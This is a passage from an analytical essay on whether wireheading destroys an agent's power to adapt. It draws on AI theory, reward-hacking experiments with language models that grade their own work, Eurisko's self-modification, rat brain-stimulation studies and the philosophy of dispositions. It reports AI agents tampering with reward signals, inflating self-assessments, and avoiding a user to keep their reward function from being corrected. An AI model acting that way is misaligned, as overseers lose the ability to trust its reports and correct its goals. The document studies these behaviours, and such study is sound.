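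All three arguments depend on the agent counting its own end as a loss of reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) show that this is partly a design choice. Some of the hypotheses that an AIXI-like agent considers predict its history only up to some point. Researchers sometimes interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that total ignorance about what comes next is an equally natural interpretation. An agent built on that interpretation might weigh the risk of its own end differently, so its urge to survive may depend on how its designers value a history that stops.

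### Could a reward-maximiser become very intelligent?

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, seem to take the opposite view from Ring and Orseau. In a footnote they say that a reinforcement-learning agent, whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, may take over its own reward function and "may not be able to become superintelligent". They reason that such an agent doesn't model itself, and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

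They disagree mostly because they have different agents in mind. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the original AIXI believes it interacts with its environment from outside, and that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. An agent with that belief could watch someone walk towards its plug and see no danger. Muehlhauser and Helm's remark fits this agent well, but not Ring and Orseau's second reward-seeker, which reasons about its own code as part of the environment.

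Muehlhauser and Helm were also writing about the reinforcement learners of 2012, and they said "may". Even if they were right, superintelligence is a far higher standard than the power to adapt. A rat can learn where someone has put its water without understanding its own brain. Their remark is still a good reason to check whether a wireheaded agent knows what its reward depends on. A robot that writes its own points but doesn't know it runs on electricity won't look for a new socket in time.

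### Intelligent agents that leave the box alone

Work on agents that refuse the box suggests that whether an agent wireheads itself depends mainly on what it is trying to maximise, rather than on its intelligence. One might treat wireheading as a sign of intelligence if every sufficiently intelligent agent did it, or as a sign of stupidity if only stupid agents did.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an AI should first use its observations and actions to learn a model of the environment, and then calculate utility from the state of the world according to that model. He compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they really are. He judges this from his picture of the world, not from what he currently sees. A film on television changes what he sees, but it doesn't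 change his opinion of the dogs because he knows it is fiction.

A cleaning robot's utility might be the probability, according to its model, that the floor is clean. If it cleans the floor, the probability might be 0.95. If it instead plays a film of a clean floor to its camera, it remembers setting up the film, so the probability stays at perhaps 0.10 and the robot will choose to clean. Hibbard's robot could recognise the trick because its model includes its own actions. If a prankster had installed the film overnight, the robot would have no such memory and could be fooled as badly as any other robot.

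Hibbard admits that he demonstrates the approach with two examples and doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The approach also needs some prior knowledge about the environment. The designer has to describe "floor" and "clean" before anyone knows what the robot's model will look like, so the description may not match anything in the model. Hibbard proves, under some usual assumptions, that an agent able to change its own utility function will choose not to, so if such an agent's goal has been rewritten, someone else probably did it.

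In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) wanted to keep the convenience of training an agent with rewards. Their agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown "true" utility function and tries to maximise that function instead of the reward. This alone doesn't prevent wireheading, because the agent can tamper with the evidence, as their chess example shows.

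A chess program doesn't know what its makers want. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the possibility that they dislike a lost game (utility −1) and 1/3 to the possibility that they like one (utility +1). A neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. The program could lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to report +1. The only possible explanation for that reading after a loss would be that its makers like it to lose, so the program expects to end up certain that losing was worth 1. It will therefore choose to lose and to deceive itself.

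Everitt and Hutter stop this with a restriction. The agent may take an action only if two of its predictions agree in every state that could result: how likely it is to *receive* each reward, and how likely the true utility function is to *give* that reward. For the loss with a rigged sensor, the probability of receiving +1 is 1, but the probability that losing really deserves +1 is only 1/3. The predictions disagree, so the agent can't take the action. Among the actions it may take, losing is worth

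2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (+1) = −1/3

and the neutral position is worth 0, so it no longer wants to lose.

Everitt and Hutter also tested this in a small simulation with 20 states, which combined five situations with four settings of the reward sensor. The ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. In most versions of the test, the restricted agent could choose only states in which the sensor was accurate. The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, so it is far from covering a robot that works all day. They say that their theorem removes the agent's incentive to wirehead itself but doesn't prevent anyone else from wireheading it.

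In a third approach, which goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent judges every plan by its *current* reward function, including plans that would change that function. The robot would then reject a plan to write its own points, because that would leave the floor dirty. A commenter in *clarifying wireheading terminology*, a LessWrong forum discussion, groups several kinds of wireheading together because an agent that planned this way would avoid them all. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) has since built the principle into practical learning agents, which reached the best possible returns in its test settings.

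An agent that refuses to wirehead may still be of little use to its makers. In one version of the grid world that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks, and visiting the user would correct it. If the agent judges by its current reward function and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. This protects its goal but leaves it as unhelpful as a wireheaded agent.

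*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), on training networks to care for someone, uses an idea similar to Hibbard's. It defines success by the real condition of the person receiving care, so falsifying a report or hiding an observation doesn't count as helping.

These designs make it hard to treat wireheading as a sign of either high or low intelligence. Two agents could learn and plan equally well, yet one would use the delusion box and the other would leave it alone, because the first maximises a reading and the second maximises what the reading is meant to measure.

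### Ideal agents and trained ones

Most of these results describe agents that always find the best policy. Trained programs often fail to find it, and recent experiments suggest that this considerably affects what a wireheaded program can still do.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) begins with a simple theorem. The theorem assumes that an agent can take a wireheading action in every state, that this action always gives the maximum reward of 1, and that honest work gives at most *r*, which is less than 1. Wireheading then beats honest work by at least 1 − *r* in every state, however much the agent cares about the future. Because the action is always available, the model excludes the danger that Ring and Orseau considered, in which something could take the shortcut away. An agent in this model never needs to adapt again, so we couldn't tell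 from its idleness whether it could.

They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. In one condition, each model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. When Llama had to summarise news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a model whose reward came from outside. We can't tell from the low score alone whether the model could no longer learn to summarise or just had nothing to gain from it. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can collect false reward and still do the task reasonably well.

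*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) compares the best possible behaviour with what a program learns. The program had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It received reward for finishing and whenever one of three artificial "needs" fell. These were needs to explore, pick things up and open doors. The total strength of the needs was the sum of their squares. Each started at 0.5, so the total started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. In some runs the program had a button that set all three needs to zero.

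Pressing the button at the start earns 0.75 at once, but pressing it again can't raise the total from the needs above 0.75. As the needs grow back, the program loses exactly as much reward as the next press can return. Finishing the task quickly earns almost 1 more. In all 200 room layouts that Metoyer checked, the program could do better by finishing the task than by any amount of pressing. The best policy was to press the button once or twice and then go to the goal, so an ideal agent would wirehead itself a little and still finish the task.

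With the button, only 2 of 80 training runs produced a program that reliably solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The programs that failed were still choosing their actions almost at random. They were doing badly even by their own reward, so they hadn't chosen the button over the task. The easy reward seems to have kept them from learning the task.

This is a different kind of damage from anything in Ring and Orseau's model, where the reward-seeker keeps all its abilities and only stops caring about the inner environment. Metoyer's programs could see the key and the door, and nobody had changed their goal, but they never learned the skill that would have brought them more reward. In one set-up, a penalty of 0.1 for each button press was enough for every run to solve the task, so the learning method was capable of it. But those programs faced the penalty from the start of training,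 so we can't tell from this result whether a program that had already spent its training pressing the button could still recover.

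## Checking the argument against wireheaded animals, people and programs

Metoyer's programs had the button from the start of training, so their failures don't show whether they would recover without it. An experimenter can test this in a rat by first teaching it something, then giving it access to the current, and finally disconnecting the wire. If the rat has only lost interest, it should go back to eating and drinking soon after the current stops, but if it has lost an ability, it should keep failing.

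### Whether wired rats starve

In popular accounts, a rat that can stimulate its own brain gives up everything else. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, writes that self-stimulation "completely displaced all interest in sex, sleep, food and water" and led to an early death. The paper gives no source for this claim, and Olds's published records match it only in part. One rat had an electrode in its hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control hunger and thirst. It pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

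Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain seemed to get enough of the current. One pressed the pedal about 1,000 times when it had access for an hour a day, and only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. Olds saw nothing similar with electrodes in the hypothalamus. Yampolskiy's remark that the appetite for direct stimulation appears insatiable is therefore true of some parts of the brain but not others.

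The evidence that rats starve comes from a setup in which they could never eat without giving up some stimulation. According to Shizgal's *Brain Stimulation Reward*, Routtenberg and Lindy found in 1965 that rats starved themselves when they could get food only in a chamber that also offered strong stimulation.

In 1981, Frank, Pritchard and Stutz found, according to the title of their paper, that rats that gave up food when their access to brain stimulation was limited didn't give it up when access was continuous. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) cite the paper in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*. The likely reason for the difference is that a rat with the lever all day can delay a meal without missing it.

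McMurray and colleagues also gave five hungry rats a choice between a lever for current and a lever for sugar pellets. The rats either preferred the sugar or had no clear preference, even when the current was strong enough to keep them pressing at close to their top speed. Five rats is a small group, and much of the older work used ordinary chow, which rats probably like less than sugar. Still, the starving rat looks like a special case that requires an electrode in the right place, a strong current and a feeding schedule that forces the rat to choose between current and food.

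### The same current without the choice

Even in that special case, the rat may still have an ability it isn't using. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this with 16 rats that had learned to press a lever for current. The rats could get water for only half an hour a day, by pressing another lever for a tenth of a millilitre at a time. Once they were doing this steadily, the experimenters switched on the lever for current, on the opposite wall, and left both levers working for four daily sessions.

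Eight of the rats almost completely stopped pressing for water, while the other eight kept pressing. After two weeks of free food and water, Rossi and Stutz repeated the whole procedure with food in place of water, and the same eight rats gave up food.

The experimenters had also recorded when each rat gave itself current. After switching off the current lever and letting the rats recover, they delivered current to each rat's brain with the same timing while only the water lever worked.

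| Phase | Current | Pressing for water by the eight self-depriving rats |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None | Steady |
| Competition, four days | One burst for each press of the other lever | Almost none |
| Recovery | None | Steady again |
| Playback, four days | Free, in the rat's own earlier pattern | About the same as in recovery |

In the playback phase, the rat's brain received the same bursts as when the rat had ignored the water, but now the rat didn't have to do anything to get them. The rat pressed for water normally. So the current hadn't quenched its thirst, left it unable to move or made it forget what the water lever was for. With food, the self-depriving rats pressed even more during playback than during recovery. Rossi and Stutz suggest that these rats were still making up for lost weight.

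This is the best evidence that a wired rat keeps a capacity it has stopped using. The only change was that the rat no longer had to choose, while the rat, the current and the water lever stayed the same.

One could still call the eight rats stupid. They had learned over many sessions that water came only in that half hour, and they would have lost little current by spending a few minutes at the water lever. Yet in four days of thirst they didn't learn to divide their time. They were adapting badly by the standard of survival, and they may have been doing badly by their own standard too, since dying would end the current.

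But the eight rats that kept drinking don't seem to have been cleverer. They had pressed for current less often even before it competed with drinking, which suggests that it was worth less to them. None of them had an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres where stimulation is especially rewarding, while seven of the eight self-depriving rats did. Rossi and Stutz point out that they couldn't separate the effect of the electrode's location from that of the reward's strength, but neither is a measure of a rat's ability.

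A more serious limit for the question of adaptation is that the experiment didn't show whether a wired rat can learn something new. The rats already knew how to press the lever, so they showed only that they had kept an old skill.

### Learning for the sake of the current

Olds at first thought the rats might be pressing out of a compulsion caused by being in a small box. To find out, he had eight rats run a maze for current and seven run it for food, all after 24 hours without eating. A rat that reached the end pressed a pedal once and then had to run the maze again from there.

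The rats running for current learned almost as fast as the rats running for food and ended up just as quick. Their first run each day is the most informative, because they hadn't yet had any current that day to excite them. That run took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days, so they must have remembered where the pedal was.

Shizgal notes that a self-stimulating rat will also look for another route if its path to the lever is blocked, as McDougall's guinea pig did on its way back to its hole. By that test, the current is a goal for the rat, and pressing the lever is more than a habit.

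Newer experiments often use light instead of a wire. In optogenetics, researchers insert a gene that makes chosen brain cells respond to light, then excite those cells through an optical fibre. Studies of reward usually target cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger closely involved in reward and learning. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, trained mice to press a lever for this light. When the experimenters changed the number of presses needed for each burst, the mice changed how fast they pressed. Rossi and colleagues suggest that the mice were controlling the rate of stimulation. Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, trained mice in a similar way and found that they soon pressed less once pressing no longer worked.

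An older experiment by Stein and Ray gives a concrete example of control. One lever gave a rat a burst of stimulation and slightly raised the current for the next burst. A second lever gave the same burst but lowered the current. *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, a web page that reproduces the results, plots the current for two rats over four and six hours. Both rats switched levers every so often and kept the current within narrow limits. A rat that wanted as much stimulation as possible would have stayed at the first lever. Ashby's homeostat also kept its magnets within limits, but it found its settings at random.

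McMurray and colleagues came closest to testing whether rats can learn a reversed rule to get the current. Thirteen rats chose between two levers, one of which gave stronger stimulation. After 100 free choices, the experimenters swapped the levers' settings, made the rats try both levers over 20 forced trials, and then gave them another 100 free choices. The rats preferred the stronger current in every part of the session. Their preference dipped slightly just after the halfway point, when one would expect the swap to cause some mistakes, but the dip was not statistically significant. This was a fairly easy test, because the forced trials let each rat sample both swapped levers before it had to choose.

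When the same rats worked for one to six sugar pellets, their preference for the larger number faded during the session, probably because they were filling up. So wired rats can look better at a task than rats working for food just because they never get full. The rats also worked for current before they worked for sugar, which might have affected their results with sugar.

In all these experiments, the animals coped with a change in how to get the current. The results would be the same if the wire had left the rats able to learn only about getting the current.

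### Learning something the wire doesn't supply

In *Intracranial self-stimulation also facilitates learning in a visual discrimination task*, García-Brito, Morgado-Bernal and colleagues (2016) studied rats that stimulated their own brains through a wire every day. The rats had to find a way out of cold water, which the wire couldn't give them. They swam in a pool two metres wide, with two cards hanging over it, one with vertical stripes and the other with horizontal stripes. A transparent platform lay just under the water near one of the cards. The cards were moved between swims, so a rat had to learn which pattern marked the platform.

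Every rat swam six times a day for five days. Right after each day's swims, 18 of them went into a box and pressed a lever for 2,500 bursts of current. Another 19 with electrodes sat in the box for 45 minutes and got no current.

From the third day, the rats given the current went to the wrong card less often than the others, although they took about as long to reach the platform. They still made fewer errors three days after the last lesson. The experimenters then moved the platform to the other pattern and gave each rat three more swims. This time, the rats given the current were slower and made more errors than the others.

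García-Brito and colleagues describe this as an impairment in cognitive flexibility. It is the most useful result so far for anyone who thinks wireheading damages the power to adapt, because the experiment used a new rule, a task unrelated to the electrical current, and a comparison group.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. García-Brito and colleagues had expected the reversal to be harder for these rats because they would remember the first rule better. Unstimulated rats might have struggled just as much if they had practised until they knew the first rule equally well, but the experiment didn't include such a group. Three swims also cover only the beginning of relearning, so the stimulated rats might have caught up later.

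The better water maze scores in the first part suggest that current can even help. This gives a little support to an anonymous writer, quoted by Yampolskiy, who argues that wireheads "could be more active and more productive" than other people because of the link between pleasure and motivation. But the rats got a fixed amount of current, in a separate box, after the day's training. They could not choose between the lever and the training, and Rossi and Stutz's results suggest that many would have skipped the training.

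### Carrying on through pain

Another way to change an animal's circumstances is to make it endure pain to reach the stimulation. Olds let rats stimulate their brains three times at one lever, then made them cross an electrified grid to a second lever for three more. He increased the shock until they refused to cross. Well-fed rats crossing for stimulation tolerated far stronger shocks than hungry rats crossing for food.

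That could be a very strong preference, or a failure to respond to the shock as a sensible animal would. Differences between individuals help a little in telling the two apart. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* reports an experiment in which mice poked their noses into a hole to get light delivered to their dopamine cells. For three one-hour sessions, every third burst of light came with a shock to the feet. Some of the mice quickly cut down on poking, while others continued as before.

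Both groups had worked about equally hard for the light in a test that demanded more effort for each burst until the mouse gave up, so a stronger desire for the light doesn't readily explain why the second group persisted. The persistent mice may have minded the shock less, been slower to connect it with the light, or understood the connection but been unable to stop. Only slowness to learn would clearly count against their intelligence. Adding a second hole that gave the same light without the shock would help show whether they had learned the connection, because a mouse that understood where the pain came from would move to the new hole.

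The mice that cut down are easier to interpret. They had spent days or weeks getting reward from a short cut, and they changed what they did when it began to have a drawback. Premise 2 is therefore false of them, at least for this change.

### Learning correctly from a false signal

Shizgal describes a theory on which a wired animal may lose neither its ability to learn nor its interest in using it, the two losses considered so far. The theory comes from temporal-difference learning, a machine learning method in which an agent predicts how much reward is coming, compares this with what it gets, and adjusts the prediction by some fraction of the difference. The difference is called the prediction error. In monkeys, bursts of activity in dopamine cells closely resemble this error.

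In a simplified example, a rat estimates the value of pressing a lever and corrects its estimate by half the error each time. If the lever brings food worth 8 and the rat's first estimate is 0, the first error is 8 and the estimate rises to 4. The next error is 4, so the estimate rises to 6, then 7, and so on towards 8. As the estimate becomes more accurate, the error shrinks towards zero.

A wire that excites the dopamine cells would produce the *error* directly. If each burst of current counts as an error of 8, the estimate goes from 0 to 4, then 8, then 12, and keeps rising, because experience never reduces the error. The rat values the lever more and more, although the lever gives it nothing. Under this theory, the rat is, in Shizgal's words, "the victim of a hallucination of value".

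Shizgal explains a problem with this version. A weak current that gave an error of 2 would raise the estimate more slowly than a strong one, but eventually to the same ceiling, and the rat should then have no preference between them. Yet rats with long experience still choose the stronger current. The theory could be right if the electrode mainly excites cells that feed into the dopamine cells. The brain could then subtract its prediction as usual, and the estimate would level off at a height that depends on the current. Light that excites the dopamine cells directly should avoid this subtraction, so Shizgal suggests comparing its effects with those of the electrode.

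If something like this is right, the rat's learning works as it should, but the wire feeds it false information. The quick drop in pressing when the current stops supports this, since the rat corrects its estimate as soon as it gets accurate results again. It would also be slightly misleading to say that the rat prefers the current. The rat would be choosing what it has learned to value most, but it would have learned this from an error that never corresponded to anything.

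Shizgal also reviews evidence that fits ordinary preference better. In economic tests, rats trade current against food and water almost as if it were more food and water, and the reward from current adds to the reward from something sweet or salty. The two accounts are compatible, because an animal can make sensible trades while misjudging what one of the goods is worth.

### People

Unlike a rat, a person with an electrode can describe how the stimulation feels. Shizgal mentions early studies in which patients chose to stimulate brain areas that correspond to the rats' favourite sites, and some patients described pleasure. Other researchers have disputed how to interpret these reports.

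People can also keep working for a reward without enjoying it much. Some long-term drug users say they still crave a drug that no longer makes them feel good. In one study that Shizgal cites, partly blocking dopamine production reduced people's craving for a drug but had no consistent effect on the euphoria they reported. For this reason, the psychologists Robinson and Berridge separate "wanting" from "liking", and think dopamine is needed for wanting but not for liking.

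This matters if we judge an agent by its own goal. A rat that presses all day may be achieving a strange goal. A drug user who craves the next dose, doesn't enjoy it and would rather stop has more than one goal, and is failing at the one they would endorse. Such a person might describe the problem accurately and know what to do about it. That would be a failure of control, and the person may still have the power to adapt, in the sense of being able to learn from experience.

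We can learn much less about ability from the human evidence than from the animal evidence. A single patient who neglected everything else for an electrode would show that this can happen to a human being, but not how often it happens or whether the patient could still learn. To find out whether the patient could learn, someone would have to test them with the stimulator on and off, as Rossi and Stutz did with rats. Patients also have electrodes because they were already ill, so an illness or its treatment could account for some of what they stop doing.

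Yampolskiy uses "wireheading" loosely enough to include more ordinary behaviour, such as students hacking into a school's computer to change their grades. There is little reason to suspect that these students have lost any ability. A student who changes a history grade this way has learned something about computers but no history, and could probably have learned the history more easily.

### Eurisko

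The best-known early case of a wireheaded program is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. It was meant to make discoveries in many fields, and it could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including those it used to judge its results.

Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's 1983 account of running Eurisko overnight. In the morning, Lenat would often find the program in a state he called "dead". During the night it had changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making new discoveries. Eurisko could meet this new standard by doing nothing, because a program that does nothing makes no errors.

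Premise 2 is entirely true of Eurisko on those nights, because it had shut itself off and would not have responded to a new problem. Ring and Orseau's ideal reward-seeker keeps its ability to reason and defends its supply of reward, but only because it would lose reward if it were destroyed. Eurisko's new rules gave it no penalty for being switched off.

Eurisko could probably still make discoveries. Lenat says that this happened often, so he must have got the program going again each time. He eventually put the judging code where Eurisko couldn't change it, which removed the short cut but didn't make the program any better at finding things. However, this is only one programmer's recollection, and he gives no figures for what Eurisko discovered before and after.

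A second incident caused a different kind of harm. Eurisko scored each of its rules by how often the rule had contributed to a good result. One new rule only searched for rules with high scores and added its own name to the list of rules that had proposed them. It soon had a very high score, because it seemed partly responsible for everything that went well.

This "parasite" rule corrupted Eurisko's record of what worked but didn't change its goal. A program that relies on such a record will spend more time on useless rules and learn less from its successes. If a rule like this spread, the program could become worse at adapting while still pursuing its goal as actively as before.

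### Language models that mark their own work

Lenat's stories have no control group, but Africa and Ting included one when they trained Llama and Mistral, the two small language models that inflated their own grades. They trained the models on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and reused the same 100 examples.

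The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the model answered and was rewarded for the answer's actual quality. In the second, it also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The second condition matters because models may overrate themselves even when doing so doesn't raise their reward.

They did so on summaries. Even when the grade did not affect the reward, it was about 0.55 higher than the true score, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grade was the reward, the gap grew to about 0.92. So roughly 0.37 of the inflation came from control over the reward, and the rest was overconfidence. On reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When the grade did not affect the reward, the models showed little or no inflation on reviews or arithmetic. Africa and Ting suspect that inflation is worse where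 it is less clear what a good answer looks like.

The training method explains why a model in the third condition would stop improving. After each answer, the method compares the reward with a running average of recent rewards. It makes the answer more likely in future if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below. Take two summaries, a fairly good one with a true score of 0.30 and a bad one with 0.05, and a model that gives itself a grade of 1 for both:

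| Who sets the reward | Running average | Result for the good summary | Result for the bad summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside scorer | 0.20 | 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10 | 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 |
| The model itself | 0.95 | 1 − 0.95 = +0.05 | 1 − 0.95 = +0.05 |

Training with the outside scorer makes good summaries more common and bad ones rarer. With self-grading, training encourages both equally, so the model can't learn which is better. Once the average also reaches 1, both results are zero and training changes nothing.

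This probably explains why Llama's summaries stayed so poor while its reward climbed. Much like Metoyer's programs, it seems never to have learned the task, though its better results with an outside reward show that it could. The summaries were scored automatically by how many words they shared with a reference summary, so the scores may underrate good summaries that use different words.

Mistral's arithmetic held up much better, and Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model might treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up. This seems doubtful here, because only the grade was rewarded in this condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit sums, and nothing in the training would have made it lose that ability. If so, its accuracy is evidence that an old skill survived, as the rats' pressing for water did, and not that the model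 kept learning.

When Rossi and Stutz switched off the current, thirst still drove the rat back to the water. But a language model in this kind of training has no second source of guidance, so while its reward is false, nothing that happens to it can improve its answers, however able it is. Africa and Ting didn't move any model from self-grading to outside grading, so their work doesn't show whether a model would recover with an accurate reward.

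Their experiment is also a poor guide to what a stronger model would do. The two models have only seven or eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Africa and Ting think much larger models might resist inflating their grades or do it less obviously. The shortcut was also about as easy to find as the pedal in Olds's box, because the experimenters asked the model for a number and used that number as its reward.

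## Reaching a verdict on a wireheaded agent

Rossi and Stutz's rats pressed for water again once they no longer had to choose between water and current, which suggests they had the ability all along. But one could reply that an ability that never shows while the wire is live isn't worth much, and that a rat going thirsty beside a working lever has lost the power to adapt in any sense that matters. To judge this reply, we need to know what it takes to have a power without using it.

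### Powers that don't show

Philosophers have mostly studied this question with simpler examples than rats. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, so being fragile isn't the same as breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the simplest theory is that a thing is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do it in those conditions. A glass is fragile, on this theory, if it would break when struck. The theory faces three well-known kinds of counterexample.

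A glass in thick packing material will survive a blow, but on the usual view it is still fragile, and the packing "masks" its fragility. A "fink" removes the disposition just when it would have shown. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. A "mimic" produces the behaviour typical of a disposition when the disposition is absent. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone nearby who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart.

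Masks, finks and mimics could all affect a cleaning robot whose charger someone has moved. If a wire holds its battery gauge at "full", the robot won't look for the charger even if it is good at searching, so the wire is a mask. If a fault erases its search program whenever the charger goes missing, the fault is a fink. If a neighbour carries the robot to the charger's new location, the neighbour is a mimic, because the robot will seem to have adapted when it hasn't.

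Lewis tried to repair the simple theory by saying that a thing has a disposition if it has some internal property that would produce the behaviour, provided the thing kept that property for long enough. This solves the sorcerer case, where the spell takes the property away. It doesn't obviously solve the packing case, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break. A wired rat is more like the packed glass, since its brain may be intact while it ignores the water.

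Manley and Wasserman, whose theory the encyclopedia also discusses, say that a thing has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of cases. Suppose a robot would find a moved charger in 90% of flats when its gauge works and in none when its gauge is stuck. If the two kinds of case are equally common, it succeeds in 45% of them. If the gauge is stuck in one case in a hundred, it succeeds in about 89%. The theory has the advantage of letting powers come in degrees, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give wireheaded cases like the stuck gauge.

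### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this distinction to AI models. They imagine a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get some wrong in a dark room or when distracted, but he still has the ability. His performance can also overstate his ability. If the forgeries in a test are all in worse condition than the real vases, he could sort them perfectly just by looking for damage.

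One proposal is roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". This leaves open whether models are agents in any serious sense. On this view, we can conclude little from a wireheaded agent's poor performance until we know whether it was trying.

The agent may also lack something it needs in order to try. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of AI models, offers a way to check for this. It compares a model's success at a task when the model is left alone, when a tester supplies the correct prerequisites, and when the tester supplies false ones. Suppose the robot watching a film of a clean floor cleans none of 20 dirty rooms when left alone, but cleans 18 when someone tells it where the dirt is. The robot was able to clean but lacked that information.

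*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates capabilities that are latent in a model, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could gain only through training. This distinction works well for an ability like arithmetic but needs more care with the power to adapt, which is partly a power to learn. A robot that finds its charger after an hour of exploring has learned something during the test, but it did so by using the power we wanted to test. If it finds the charger only after its makers install a better learning program, they have probably given it a power it didn't have.

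Being capable of something is also different from being disposed to do it. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give the example of someone who is capable of smoking but not disposed to smoke. A wired rat clearly isn't disposed to look for water while its pedal works, but it might still meet the adaptive definition, which requires only a capacity. Handfield and Bird add that something can interfere with a capacity too, so the distinction doesn't settle the matter by itself.

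### Masked or gone

An argument in Tugby's *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions* (2016) supports the "masked" side. Tugby imagines a robot called Batfink that carries enough electric charge to kill anyone who touches it. A built-in device disconnects the battery at the first touch, so nobody gets hurt. If someone detached the device and changed nothing else, Batfink would certainly be able to electrocute people. The only change would be the device's absence, and Tugby argues that an absence can't give a thing a new power. Batfink must therefore have had the power already.

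Tugby turns this into a test with two conditions. The thing must have a part that we would ordinarily think gives it the power, and it must be possible to remove whatever is interfering without adding anything else. A wired rat seems to pass, because it has the brain of an animal that can learn, and unplugging the stimulator adds nothing to that brain.

Tugby contrasts Batfink with an example from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, a knife-shaped piece of butter that would cut wood if it turned to steel. The butter can't cut wood now, because the steel would have to come from outside it. A program that could adapt again only after its makers rebuilt the part that learns would fail the test for the same reason.

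On the other side, Handfield and Bird deny that a thing can have a power if something more or less permanent inside it always blocks that power. They compare two people who drink milk. Joon is lactose intolerant but adds the enzyme lactase to his drinks, so he feels fine. Jim's body makes its own lactase. We say that Joon is still intolerant and has taken an antidote, but it would be odd to say the same of Jim, because his lactase is part of him. He simply isn't lactose intolerant. If a wire is part of a rat in the way that lactase is part of Jim, the rat lacks the power to adapt, rather than having a power that the wire masks.

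Another argument for "gone" is that the rat may be unable to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes Keith Lehrer's case of someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets. This person would succeed in taking one if they chose to, but they can't choose to. So an agent can be unable to do something even though it would succeed if it tried. Similarly, perhaps the rat would easily find its water if it looked, but nothing could make it look while the pedal worked.

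This seems to show that the rat can't get a drink, in one ordinary sense of "can't". It is less clear that it shows a lack of intelligence. The person with the aversion knows how to pick up a sweet, and we wouldn't think them less intelligent for leaving it in the bowl. But their aversion affects only sweets. An agent that could never try anything except pressing its pedal would fail to respond to almost every change. Anyone who, like Wang, counts the attempt as the adaptation has good reason to say that this agent has lost the power to adapt.

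### Where the agent ends and the wire begins

Much of this dispute depends on whether the wire is part of the agent. Handfield and Bird illustrate the problem using a pile of uranium large enough to melt down. Boron rods hang above it, and a fail-safe drops them into the pile if the radiation gets too high. The uranium alone is still disposed to melt down, but the uranium, rods and fail-safe together make up a different object, which isn't disposed to melt down as long as the fail-safe works.

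We can describe a wired rat in the same two ways. If the rat is the agent and the wire is part of its environment, cutting the wire changes the environment, as moving the water bottle would. A rat that then finds its water had the power to adapt all along. But if the agent is the rat and the wire together, cutting the wire creates a different agent. The recovery then shows that the new agent can adapt, but not that the old one could.

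More experiments on the rat wouldn't tell us which description to use. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and that important facts about the agent can change with the boundary. They mention the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which we can treat as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The boundary can be even less clear in a program. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that if a programmer writes everything as one long series of instructions, it may not be obvious which lines are the agent and which are its environment.

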